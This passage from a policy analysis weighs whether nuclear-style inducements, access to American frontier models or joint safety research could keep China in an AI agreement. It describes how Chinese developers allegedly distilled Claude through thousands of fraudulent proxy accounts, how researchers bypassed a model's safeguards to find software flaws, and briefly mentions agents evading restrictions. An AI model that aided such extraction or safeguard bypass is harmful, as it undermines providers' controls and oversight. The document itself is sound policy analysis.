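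Later events support Lewis on the harm done by ending the deal. According to the Berggruen Institute's *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point with North Korea*, North Korea in October 2002 had no nuclear weapons, less than a few kilograms of plutonium and only a fledgling centrifuge programme. *North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin, 2021) estimates that it had enough material for four to six bombs in 2008, about 25 in 2016 and about 45 in 2020, all with high uncertainty. Siegfried Hecker is a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited Yongbyon several times.

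KEDO withheld the oil, the quickest penalty it had, to punish North Korea for breaking its word over uranium, and lost the freeze on plutonium as a result. The fuel rods had never left the country, so North Korea could go back to making bombs within months. Cutting off a self-sufficient state ends whatever restraint the benefit was securing, so a provider may have good reason to continue the benefit in return for partial compliance.

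### Why North Korea asked for reactors it could not run alone

*Normalization by Other Means* (Lawrence, 2020) argues that the choice of nuclear reactors for North Korea makes no sense if they were simply a bribe. Power stations burning coal or oil would have been cheaper, quicker to build and easier to connect to the country's grid, and North Korea knew that it could not fuel or operate the reactors without continual Western help. In Lawrence's account, the reactors appealed to both sides because they would tie North Korea and the United States together for decades, which no written promise could do. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, told Lawrence that the aim was to "hardwire us all in".

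Lawrence draws mainly on American documents and interviews, which are better evidence of Washington's intentions than of Pyongyang's. But State Department analysts reported in 1993 that the regime was arguing over the reactors. Its conservatives warned that they would make the country technically dependent, while its realists wanted them as an opening to the West. The facts are also consistent with the regime wanting the reactors as a way to keep its options open, since they would take a decade to build and postponed the inspections and dismantling for about as long.

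If Lawrence is right, a benefit can keep a state in an agreement by making it dependent, even when something cheaper would meet the same need. North Korea never became dependent because it never received a working reactor. Lawrence blames much of this on American politics, because members of Congress were unwilling to pay for the reactors once they saw them as a reward for bad behaviour.

### Tarapur and the American deal with India

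In India's case, the supplier withdrew a benefit that other suppliers could replace. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to India's first nuclear power station, and in exchange India accepted safeguards on the station. General Electric built it at Tarapur, near Bombay, and it began running on the American uranium in 1969.

India refused to open its other nuclear sites to inspectors, so the American export law of 1978 put the fuel supply for its Tarapur power station in doubt. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter overruled his own regulators to send one more shipment, and the Senate allowed it by two votes. Indian officials argued that if the United States broke its contract, India would no longer owe it safeguards at Tarapur and could reprocess the used fuel as it wished. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel, and India kept the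 station under inspection. China and Russia later replaced France as suppliers.

India therefore accepted inspections at one power station for as long as somebody supplied its fuel. Withholding the fuel did not persuade India to open the rest of its nuclear programme to inspection, and India tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The United States imposed sanctions after those tests and had lifted most of them by the end of 2001.

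Washington then offered India a much larger benefit. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek to open civil nuclear trade to India, although India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. India badly needed the trade because its mines could not supply enough uranium, and by 2008 its power reactors were running at little more than half their capacity. The deal took three years because it required a change in American law, a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and an exception from the main nuclear exporters, which they made in September 2008.

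India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, under permanent safeguards by 2014. It also promised to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing, to tighten its export controls and not to spread enrichment or reprocessing technology. It kept the other eight power reactors, its breeder programme and its weapons plants closed to inspectors, and it accepted no limit on how much bomb material it could make. India would decide whether each future reactor was civilian.

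The US-India nuclear deal is still in force, largely because it requires little of India and lets it import uranium it needs. India has bought uranium from Russia, Kazakhstan, Canada and others, and it has not tested a weapon since 1998. American companies gained much less. A 2010 Indian law exposed reactor suppliers to claims after an accident, and by 2025 no American firm had built a power reactor there under the deal. Washington's wider aim was to gain India as a partner to balance China. Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* includes the deal among its examples of nuclear suppliers using civil aid to win influence.

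Opponents warned that imported uranium would help the weapons programme even if all of it stayed in civilian reactors. India had been dividing its scarce domestic uranium between electricity and bombs. Once foreign uranium fed the inspected reactors, India could use more of its own for weapons. Outside estimates put India's arsenal at 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 in 2025, but they can't show how much of the growth the imports made possible.

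An AI agreement would face the same problem if it shared compute. Suppose China received access to foreign data centres for medical research. It could move its medical work there and free its own chips for whatever the agreement limited. Inspectors who checked only the foreign data centres would find only medical research.

### What sanctions relief bought from Iran

Iran had suspended enrichment once before, in 2003, during talks with Britain, France and Germany. It resumed its nuclear work in 2005 when the talks broke down. The Europeans had offered trade, reactors and a guaranteed supply of fuel if Iran gave up enrichment for good, and Iran refused. Over the next decade it went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000.

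Sanctions grew over the same years. From 2012, American and European sanctions cut Iran's oil exports from about 2.5 million barrels a day to little more than 1 million. Negotiations moved quickly only after 2013, when the United States dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. In July 2015 Iran signed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

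Iran agreed to enrich uranium with only about 5,000 of its simplest centrifuges, and to no more than 3.67 percent. It cut its stock of enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300 and removed the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium. Most of these limits were to last 10 or 15 years. The United States estimated that they lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. In return, the UN, the European Union and the United States lifted the sanctions they had imposed over the nuclear programme.

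A separate part of the deal, Annex III, promised help with civilian nuclear work. It covered the following:

- Foreign partners would help to redesign the Arak reactor so that it made far less plutonium.
- The underground enrichment plant at Fordow would become a research centre, with Russia helping to make isotopes for medicine and industry there.
- Iran could expect cooperation on new power and research reactors, reactor fuel, safety, the treatment of waste and nuclear fusion.

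Sanctions relief reached Iran within months of the limits on its nuclear program taking effect in January 2016. Its oil exports roughly doubled, it regained access to tens of billions of dollars held abroad, and its economy grew by more than 12 percent in the following year. The government got less investment than it had hoped for, because large foreign banks still feared the remaining American sanctions. Annex III of the deal, which covered civil nuclear cooperation, produced much less than sanctions relief did. Chinese and Russian specialists began work at Arak and Fordow, and the European Union paid for some nuclear safety projects, but Iran had received no new reactor by the time the United States left the deal in May 2018.

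President Donald Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Iran continued to comply for a year while European governments looked for ways to preserve its trade. They created a payment channel, but it completed only one transaction. From May 2019 Iran exceeded the limits one at a time, announcing each step in advance and saying it would reverse them if the sanctions relief returned. It restarted enrichment at Fordow that November, and the Russian firm there suspended the isotope project. Iran kept enriching, so it evidently valued the project far less than the oil trade.

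Iran could move quickly because the deal had put its surplus centrifuges into sealed storage and its engineers still had their knowledge. By June 2025 it held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. American and Israeli strikes that month badly damaged its enrichment plants, but Iran then shut inspectors out of the bombed sites, and the IAEA could no longer account for the uranium. In September 2025 the three European governments restored UN sanctions, and in October Iran declared that all the deal's limits had ended.

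### Separating the benefits from the pressure

In all three cases, the state had a reason besides the benefit to make a deal, so it is hard to say how much the benefit achieved.

Iran's deal depended most on earlier punishment. Iran wanted relief from sanctions that the other parties had imposed, and lifting them cost those parties almost nothing and brought them trade. But sanctions alone did not cap Iran's centrifuges, whose number rose for years while the sanctions tightened. They gave Iran a reason to bargain, and Iran agreed to limits when the other parties offered to lift the sanctions and accepted some enrichment.

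North Korea bargained under the threat of an air strike and after losing its Soviet patron. The oil was useful but minor compared with the regime's stated goal of ending American hostility. According to a History News Network essay defending the deal, the promise to normalise relations mattered "above all". India had already withstood years of sanctions, and China and Pakistan gave it lasting reasons to keep its weapons. In exchange for benefits, it made the one concession that did not affect those weapons.

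In *Deproliferation Dynamics*, Mehta (2014) studied states that began nuclear weapons activity between 1945 and 2007, and notes that nearly three times as many later stopped as continued. She finds that political and military rewards were associated with a higher chance of stopping, while economic sanctions and military force may have lowered it. In her bargaining model, states that value the bomb less are more likely to accept rewards, but states that value it highly also accept them if they expect an attack.

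Her later book gives pressure a larger role. According to *Delaying Doomsday*, a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, she concludes that states most often reverse course when the United States offers rewards that let leaders save face and threatens punishment if they persist. The reviewer objects that she records sanctions only as present or absent, so a freeze on a few officials' assets counts the same as an oil embargo. He adds that fear of attack is also one of the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

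Petrovics, in *The Right Tool for the Job*, uses a finer measure. Instead of asking whether a state finally gave up, she records each year in which a state seeking weapons reduced or expanded its enrichment and reprocessing plants. She then compares states that had faced a given policy in the previous year with states that had not:

| Policy in the previous year | Reduced plants, with the policy | Reduced plants, without it | Expanded plants, with the policy | Expanded plants, without it |
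|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear cooperation agreement | 12% | 5% | 15% | 14% |
| Limited defence agreement | 14% | 6% | 14% | 15% |
| Foreign aid | 6% | 9% | 13% | 16% |
| Sanctions over the nuclear programme | 6% | 9% | 16% | 14% |
| Military dispute in which the state was the target | 9% | 6% | 16% | 10% |

When Petrovics controls for the other policies and for changes over time, cooperation agreements still raise the odds of a reduction by about 80 percent. Defence agreements no longer have a statistically reliable effect, and neither do sanctions or aid. She argues that a lasting commitment, unlike a cash payment, reassures a state about its security. In this respect the nuclear record matches the formal models, in which a benefit must be ongoing.

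Petrovics's results support benefits less strongly than they first appear to. Military disputes raise the odds of a reduction even more, nearly tripling them, though they also nearly double the odds of an expansion. Her measure tracks the size of plants, which is not the same as restraint. Of the 103 years of reduction she lists, 58 belong to the five recognised nuclear powers, which kept their bombs. India has no years of reduction, because safeguards on a power reactor do not close a reprocessing plant. Reverse causation is also possible, since a state that has already decided to wind down its programme makes an attractive partner for a cooperation agreement.

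Sanctions may work better than their poor record suggests. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that since the late 1970s they have deterred states from starting weapons programmes but have not stopped programmes already under way. States that depended heavily on the United States expected to be sanctioned and did not start. Those that went ahead were insulated from sanctions, so sanctions failed in the cases where they were imposed. China would also be insulated if it made its own chips.

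Volpe (2015) argues in *Proliferation Persuasion* that the ability to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel gives states the most bargaining leverage soon after they acquire it, using Japan, North Korea and Iran as cases. This suggests that the best time to negotiate with China over chips may be when its industry is advanced enough to matter but not yet self-sufficient.

### How strong is the case for benefits?

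Supporters of benefits can point out that North Korea and Iran broke their main limits only after the other side had stopped delivering the promised benefits. North Korea made no new plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years, while the United States spent roughly $100 million a year or less on oil for it. It never finished the two larger reactors, even after the deal collapsed, because the unfinished structures had decayed during the freeze. Iran complied for more than two years while receiving sanctions relief, and for another year after the United States had withdrawn it. Both programmes grew under pressure alone. On this view, the bargains failed because the United States changed the terms after an election, not because the recipients were self-sufficient.

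Opponents can answer that no benefit removed the ability to make bomb material. North Korea kept its fuel rods, Iran its centrifuges, and India everything it needed for weapons. North Korea began work on a second route to the bomb while it was still receiving oil, as a state would if it meant to collect the benefit and keep the option of building weapons. Relations with an adversary also tend to worsen for other reasons, such as a missile test or a regional war, and a benefit that lawmakers must renew every year will not last long when that happens. India's deal lasted because it demanded no restraint on weapons.

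The evidence favours the supporters' view that benefits can restrain such a state, but also the opponents' view that the restraint is temporary. Governments accepted limits in return for benefits, but only for a few years and on quantities that inspectors could count, and they kept the means to resume. Such limits can still justify the benefits. Eight years without new plutonium was a large gain, and an equally long limit on the most dangerous AI development might be a larger one, though the other members would need a plan for when it ended.

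China would be a harder case than any of the three. The strongest inducement offered to Iran was relief from sanctions that had halved its oil exports, and the United States could not hurt China's economy that much without badly hurting its own. The most similar inducement it could offer China is relief from existing chip controls, which becomes less valuable as China learns to do without foreign chips.

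## Would access to frontier models keep such a state in?

Access to American frontier models might keep its value longer than relief from chip controls, because developers replace these models every few months and a state that left the agreement would lose access to future models as well as current ones. How much this would hurt China depends mainly on how far its models trail the American ones and how much its developers could learn from the models they had been using.

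### Five forms of access

Consumer use through a website or an app gives away the least. The developer stores the conversations, so it can see what people ask, and it can cap each account's use, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. It knows much less about who the users are. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. An American offer could begin by lifting that restriction.

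Businesses usually buy access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. The developer can demand proof of identity, record every request, limit how many a customer sends per minute and cancel a customer's key. It can also run classifiers, small AI systems that check each exchange and stop the model from answering when a request looks dangerous. But the developer cannot see what customers do with the answers, and the customer may not be the one using the model. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), companies embed such models in internal tools and automated systems, whose users may never log in to the developer's service.

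Some customers get a stronger model, or one with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's Project Glasswing does this for organisations that defend computer systems. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) put the number of participants at about 200 in June 2026, including the US government, and Anthropic has extended the programme to more than fifteen countries. The provider knows who each of these customers is and can drop one without affecting the rest. But it also answers requests from them that it would refuse from the public, so it depends more on their honesty. A state could ask for places in such a programme for its banks, hospitals and power companies.

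A model can also run in a data centre in the recipient's country, which suits a government that wants to keep its citizens' data there. The provider then sees only the records that the host releases, and the host's engineers might switch off the filters. The provider can keep some control by encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can unlock them, and by refusing to issue new keys if the recipient breaks the rules. This protection depends on the chips' security features, so if China insisted on running the model on its own chips, an American company would have to trust features that Huawei had designed.

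A provider that transfers a model's weights can no longer see requests, refuse them or take the model back, and the recipient can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The provider can withhold only the next version. Remote access can be cut off, as the United States could cut off reactor fuel, but transferred weights stay with the recipient, much as India's engineers kept their training.

As long as the provider keeps the model on its own computers, it can also vary what it offers. It can share an older model, run a model more slowly, limit how many copies work at once, or offer a model that does only one job.

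### How distillation turns access into capability

Remote access still lets a recipient copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Suppose a developer wants its model to fix bugs in software. Its engineers write thousands of programming tasks and send them to the teacher, which returns code and an explanation for each. They run the code, discard what fails, and train the student on the rest until it tends to produce similar answers. The student learns the skill without its developer having to work out how the teacher learned it.

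Engineers can also have the teacher score the student's answers and use those scores as rewards during training. They can also show the teacher a finished answer and ask it to write out reasoning that leads to it. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, but American companies object when competitors distil their models without permission.

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

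| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic thinks the developer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, and safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic says the developers went through proxy services, which resell access to American models through networks of false accounts and open a new account whenever a provider closes one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within a day. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee, according to Just Security, an online journal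 of law and policy.

The US government made the same accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote in a memo that groups based mainly in China were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American AI models (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). He added that the resulting models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, 2026, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*).

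In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the agencies estimated that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) since late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction.

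China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and said China would retaliate if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Global Times). Moonshot denied that distillation explained the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credited changes to the model's architecture (VOA, 2026, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*). None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

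Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with these companies and supports export controls. Outsiders also cannot check the account records behind its attributions. There is independent evidence, however, that Chinese developers distil American models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents and found the practice in ordinary industrial use, with official encouragement. Those documents do not show that anybody used false accounts, or how much distillation contributed to the best Chinese models.

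Distillation seems to help with only part of building a model. DeepSeek trained its V3 model of 2024 on about 14.8 trillion tokens, and even 50 billion tokens of output from American models would be about a third of 1 percent of that. Such data matters in post-training, the later stage in which developers refine particular skills, and much less in pretraining, which builds a model's general ability and takes most of the compute. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, similarly told VOA that blocking distillation would slow updates to existing models in the near term, while cutting off overseas compute would do more harm to the next generation. Distillation is therefore a weaker form of conversion than making plutonium in a research reactor. It can shorten a state's lag in coding or reasoning, but the state still has to train its own large model.

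An AI agreement that gave China lawful access to frontier models would make distillation harder to spot. Anthropic looks for thousands of similar requests, across many linked accounts, aimed at one narrow skill. If a million people in China each sent 20 requests a day, they would produce more exchanges in one day than Anthropic attributed to all three companies, and a developer could spread its own requests among theirs.

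Providers can respond by hiding more of a model's reasoning or refusing more requests, but both make the service less useful to honest customers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a feature that had made reasoning easier to extract. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July, but by mid-October Washington had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment.

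### What a lag of four months or twelve is worth

Access to frontier models is worth more to a state the further its own models lag behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI put open-weight models about four months behind the frontier. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Open-weight models are a reasonable stand-in for China's best, because several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. The real gap may be larger, because developers can tune a model for the tests that researchers use, and because the comparison leaves out anything American companies have built but not released.

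The value of access depends on how far China's own models lag behind the best. Suppose the best model in the world is worth 100 a year to China, in the invented units of the participation condition, and that the usefulness of the best models doubles every year. If China's own models are four months behind, they are worth 79, so access to the best one adds 21. If they are twelve months behind, they are worth 50, and access adds 50. In the earlier illustration, a state that made its own chips needed a benefit of 35 to stay, or 40 if it could take know-how away with it. Access alone would therefore be enough with a twelve-month lag, but would supply only a little more than half of the benefit needed with a four-month lag.

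The result also depends on how fast models improve:

| Time for the best models to double in usefulness | Value of access at a 4-month lag | Value of access at a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 11 | 29 |
| 12 months | 21 | 50 |
| 6 months | 37 | 75 |

These figures assume that the provider shares its best model, which it would probably not do. If usefulness doubles every year, a six-month-old model would be worth 21 to a state twelve months behind and nothing to a state four months behind. Distillation also reduces the value of access. If it helped the recipient cut its lag from twelve months to six, the value of continued access to the best model would fall from 50 to 29, and the recipient could leave more easily.

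The limits in the agreement would also change the lag. If every member had to stop at the same level of capability, Chinese developers might reach it a few months after American ones, and access would then add very little. If the agreement restrained China and let American companies continue, the lag would widen every year and access would become more valuable, but China would be unlikely to sign on those terms if it could make its own chips.

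Access to foreign models currently also saves China scarce compute, because the provider runs them on its own chips. While China cannot meet domestic demand for chips, this saving may matter as much as the quality of the models. Chip independence would remove this part of the benefit.

New American restrictions may widen the lag for a while. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from about six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Just before each new release, its best model would then be up to six months older than it would otherwise have been. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November 2026, was already late and may not appear before 2027. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA he expects the effect to vary by company, because Moonshot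 and Alibaba rely heavily on Nvidia chips abroad while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. He calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

If it can, the lag will probably stay short, and access will lose value just when the other members need a replacement for chip denial. The main exception would be if the frontier starts to move much faster, for example because AI systems take over more of the research. A four-month lag would then be a greater disadvantage for China, as the bottom row of the table shows.

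### Which access China might want most

Defensive cybersecurity tools are an obvious candidate. Anthropic said in April 2026 that an earlier Mythos model had found thousands of flaws in software, and few organisations can use such models. The measured lag is also somewhat longer on cyber tasks than in general. On the same assumptions, access would add about a third of the best tool's value with a seven-month lag, compared with a fifth with a four-month lag.

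A model can find the flaws in a program only by examining it. A Chinese bank or grid operator that used an American model would show an American company its code and, in effect, a list of its weak points. States resist arms inspections for the same reason. Hosting the model in China would solve this problem for China but make it harder for the provider to keep attackers from using it.

A provider could instead keep the model to itself and use it to scan widely used software, such as open-source operating systems. It could then warn Chinese maintainers of serious flaws some weeks before the public hears of them. Everyone gets the repair once it is published, so only the early warning could serve as an inducement. Washington would hesitate even over the early warning, because a 2021 Chinese regulation requires technology companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry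 ministry within 48 hours, and American officials suspect that Chinese hackers benefit from those reports.

Medical and scientific models are less sensitive. A provider could let Chinese hospitals run a narrow model, such as one that reads scans, with little risk, since training a general model on its outputs would not improve it much. But narrow models are also easier to replicate, and researchers already publish many good ones. Google DeepMind, for example, has released the weights of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, for anyone to use.

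A frontier model that can plan experiments and write the code to analyse them would be worth far more to a Chinese laboratory, but its provider would also worry more about it. A model skilled in biology can help someone make a weapon. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to vetted users, including selected researchers in biology, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. A frontier model's breadth makes it useful, but also makes its answers good material for distillation. So the models that are safest to share tend to be the ones China would miss least.

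### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly foreigners could lose access to frontier models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a few vetted partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter ordering it, under export control law, to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running.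 Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. National Law Review describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws in its tests. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if the tests were sound, the order kept foreigners from a capability that a Chinese developer already offered.

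On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on future model releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

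The order showed that a provider can withhold access within hours, but it also cut off the provider's own citizens. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the technology industry. To cut off one state and spare everyone else, a government would need identity checks in place beforehand. Without them, carrying out the threat would also harm its own users, which would make the threat less credible.

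The reason for the order matters more to a recipient, because it needs to be able to count on keeping access as long as it complies. In June, foreign customers lost access because of a suspected weakness in an American product. They had not caused the loss and could not have prevented it.

### Whether Beijing would rely on American models

China's government already keeps foreign models away from its public. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require companies offering generative AI to people in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" in what their models produce, and regulators can have foreign services blocked if they do not comply. Apple builds OpenAI's ChatGPT into iPhones elsewhere but turned to Alibaba for those it sells in China. Other laws require a security review before organisations send important data abroad and restrict foreign access to Chinese genetic material.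 These laws would complicate medical research on an American service.

The 2023 rules do not apply to companies and research institutes that use a model only internally, so Beijing could allow American models in laboratories and software firms without changing the rules. Chinese developers have gone to considerable trouble to reach these models without permission, which shows that access appeals to them. But proxies also weaken the inducement, because a state that left the agreement could go back to buying some of the same access through them.

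Chinese officials would worry about depending on American models. Dennis and colleagues warn that providers can use shared benefits to coerce the recipients, and the June order gave Chinese planners a recent example. The foreign ministry attributes China's progress in AI to "self-reliance", and a government that has turned away Nvidia chips for that reason would hardly let its power grid or its army depend on an American API. It would more likely permit American models for work that could continue without them and keep Chinese models ready to replace them. That precaution would leave China with little to lose if the provider cut it off.

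### How access does on the five tests

A provider controls remote access, through an app, an API or a higher tier, much better than a model that runs in China or weights that it has handed over, and the forms differ accordingly:

| Test | Remote access | Model hosted in China | Weights handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the provider withhold it? | Yes, within hours, apart from what proxies resell | Partly, since China controls the building | Only later versions |
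| Does it arrive continuously? | Yes | Yes | Only if new versions follow |
| Is it hard to replicate? | For as long as China lags | For as long as China lags | No, China has the model |
| Is it hard to convert? | Partly, because of distillation | Partly, and China might steal the weights | No |
| Would China believe in its delivery? | Doubtful after June 2026 | More readily | Yes, for versions it already has |

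Remote access does best on the tests that matter most to the provider. It does worst on replication and belief, and replication is probably the more serious problem at today's lag. China would have to wait only four months for a domestic model that does the same work, so American access would have to come with other benefits to keep a chip-independent China in the agreement. Access could do more if the lag grew to a year.

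An agreement could make the promise of access more credible by requiring the provider to give, say, 90 days' notice before cutting anyone off and to state which breach was the reason. China would then know that it could not lose the service overnight because of someone else's mistake. But a member about to lose access would also have 90 days to collect as many of the model's answers as it could.

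## Would joint safety research keep such a state in?

A provider could offer joint safety research along with model access. The research would aim to prevent disasters caused by people misusing advanced AI or by AI systems acting against their operators' wishes, and each state has something to learn from the other. But a provider also benefits when its rival's systems are safer, so it can't easily threaten to withhold safety findings from a state that leaves.

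### What the two states could share

Safety work that rivals might exchange includes the following:

- Evaluation methods test what a model can do and how it behaves. A tester might have a model try to break into a practice network, or leave it an opportunity to cheat.
- Incident reports explain how a system failed, for example how an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) got around its restrictions.
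- Verification techniques let one state check another's claims, such as how much compute a training run used.
- Interpretability research studies what the calculations inside a model represent. It might one day let engineers find a harmful aim that the model's answers don't reveal.
- Alignment methods train a model to do what its developers intend.
- Weight protection keeps thieves, including foreign intelligence services, from copying a trained model.

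In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) distinguish coordination, in which each side pursues a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work jointly. Coordination is easier between rivals. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues for "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic. The Center for American Progress goes further in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), suggesting that the two governments also share AI research. An inducement would need to be closer to sharing research, because parallel work gives the recipient little that a provider could later take away.

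### Which kinds raise capability or expose secrets

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of cooperating with a rival on safety. It could advance the most capable AI in the world, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. They apply these risks to four areas of work. The table combines the two risks about capability:

| Area | Could it raise capability? | Could it expose secrets? | Could a partner sabotage it? |
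|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Rarely, since most of it confirms claims that a state has already made | Yes, if the work requires details of chips or visits to data centres | Yes, by hiding a flaw that lets a state fake compliance |
| Shared standards | Very little, since they record what all parties know | Very little, unless they are highly detailed | Not directly, though states may bend standards to favour their own firms |
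| Shared infrastructure | Possibly, because software and compute have many uses | Possibly, if it builds on national systems | Yes, through tampering or misuse |
| Evaluations | Yes, if partners share ways to draw out a model's best performance | Yes, for tests of cyberattack or weapons skills | Yes, if joint tests give partners access to models |

They judge verification and shared standards to be the easier areas for rivals, without ruling out the other two.

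A method for proving how much compute a training run used does not improve the model. But an inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also see how the operator guards it. Partners can limit such leaks by agreeing in advance on what a method will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly over one another's territory, the aircraft carry only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. Partners could also publish the verification software and pay outsiders to find flaws in it, which would make it harder to keep a flaw hidden.

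States also have more reason to trust a tool they helped design. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped the two governments agree on how to check a limit on the size of tests.

Shared standards could cover incidents and the protection of model weights. Two governments can agree on what counts as an incident, and which incidents to report, without describing any particular incident. They can also agree on how well developers should protect weights while keeping their own security measures secret, as countries already do with encryption. An incident report is more sensitive because it may describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed.

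Evaluations carry more risk because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model. Telling language models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and some developers now include the instruction in their products. A tester who shared a similar discovery with a rival would improve the rival's models. A state that wants a model with weapons skills could also use a test of those skills to measure its progress. Tests for false or biased answers pose much less danger.

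These four areas leave out interpretability and most alignment research, which look riskier by the same reasoning. Bucknall and colleagues mention one alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as an example of safety work that also improves performance. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained further to give the kind they prefer. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Interpretability is harder to judge. A tool that finds a harmful aim in a model might also help engineers see why the model makes mistakes. Researchers would learn most by using the tool on the weights of an advanced model, which neither state is likely to hand over.

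### How the United States shared nuclear safety with rivals

Nuclear states have faced a similar choice. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, studied when the United States chose to share technology that protects nuclear weapons against accidents and unauthorised use. According to Hatz's summary of Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the decision depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other.

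A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides wanted to prevent accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

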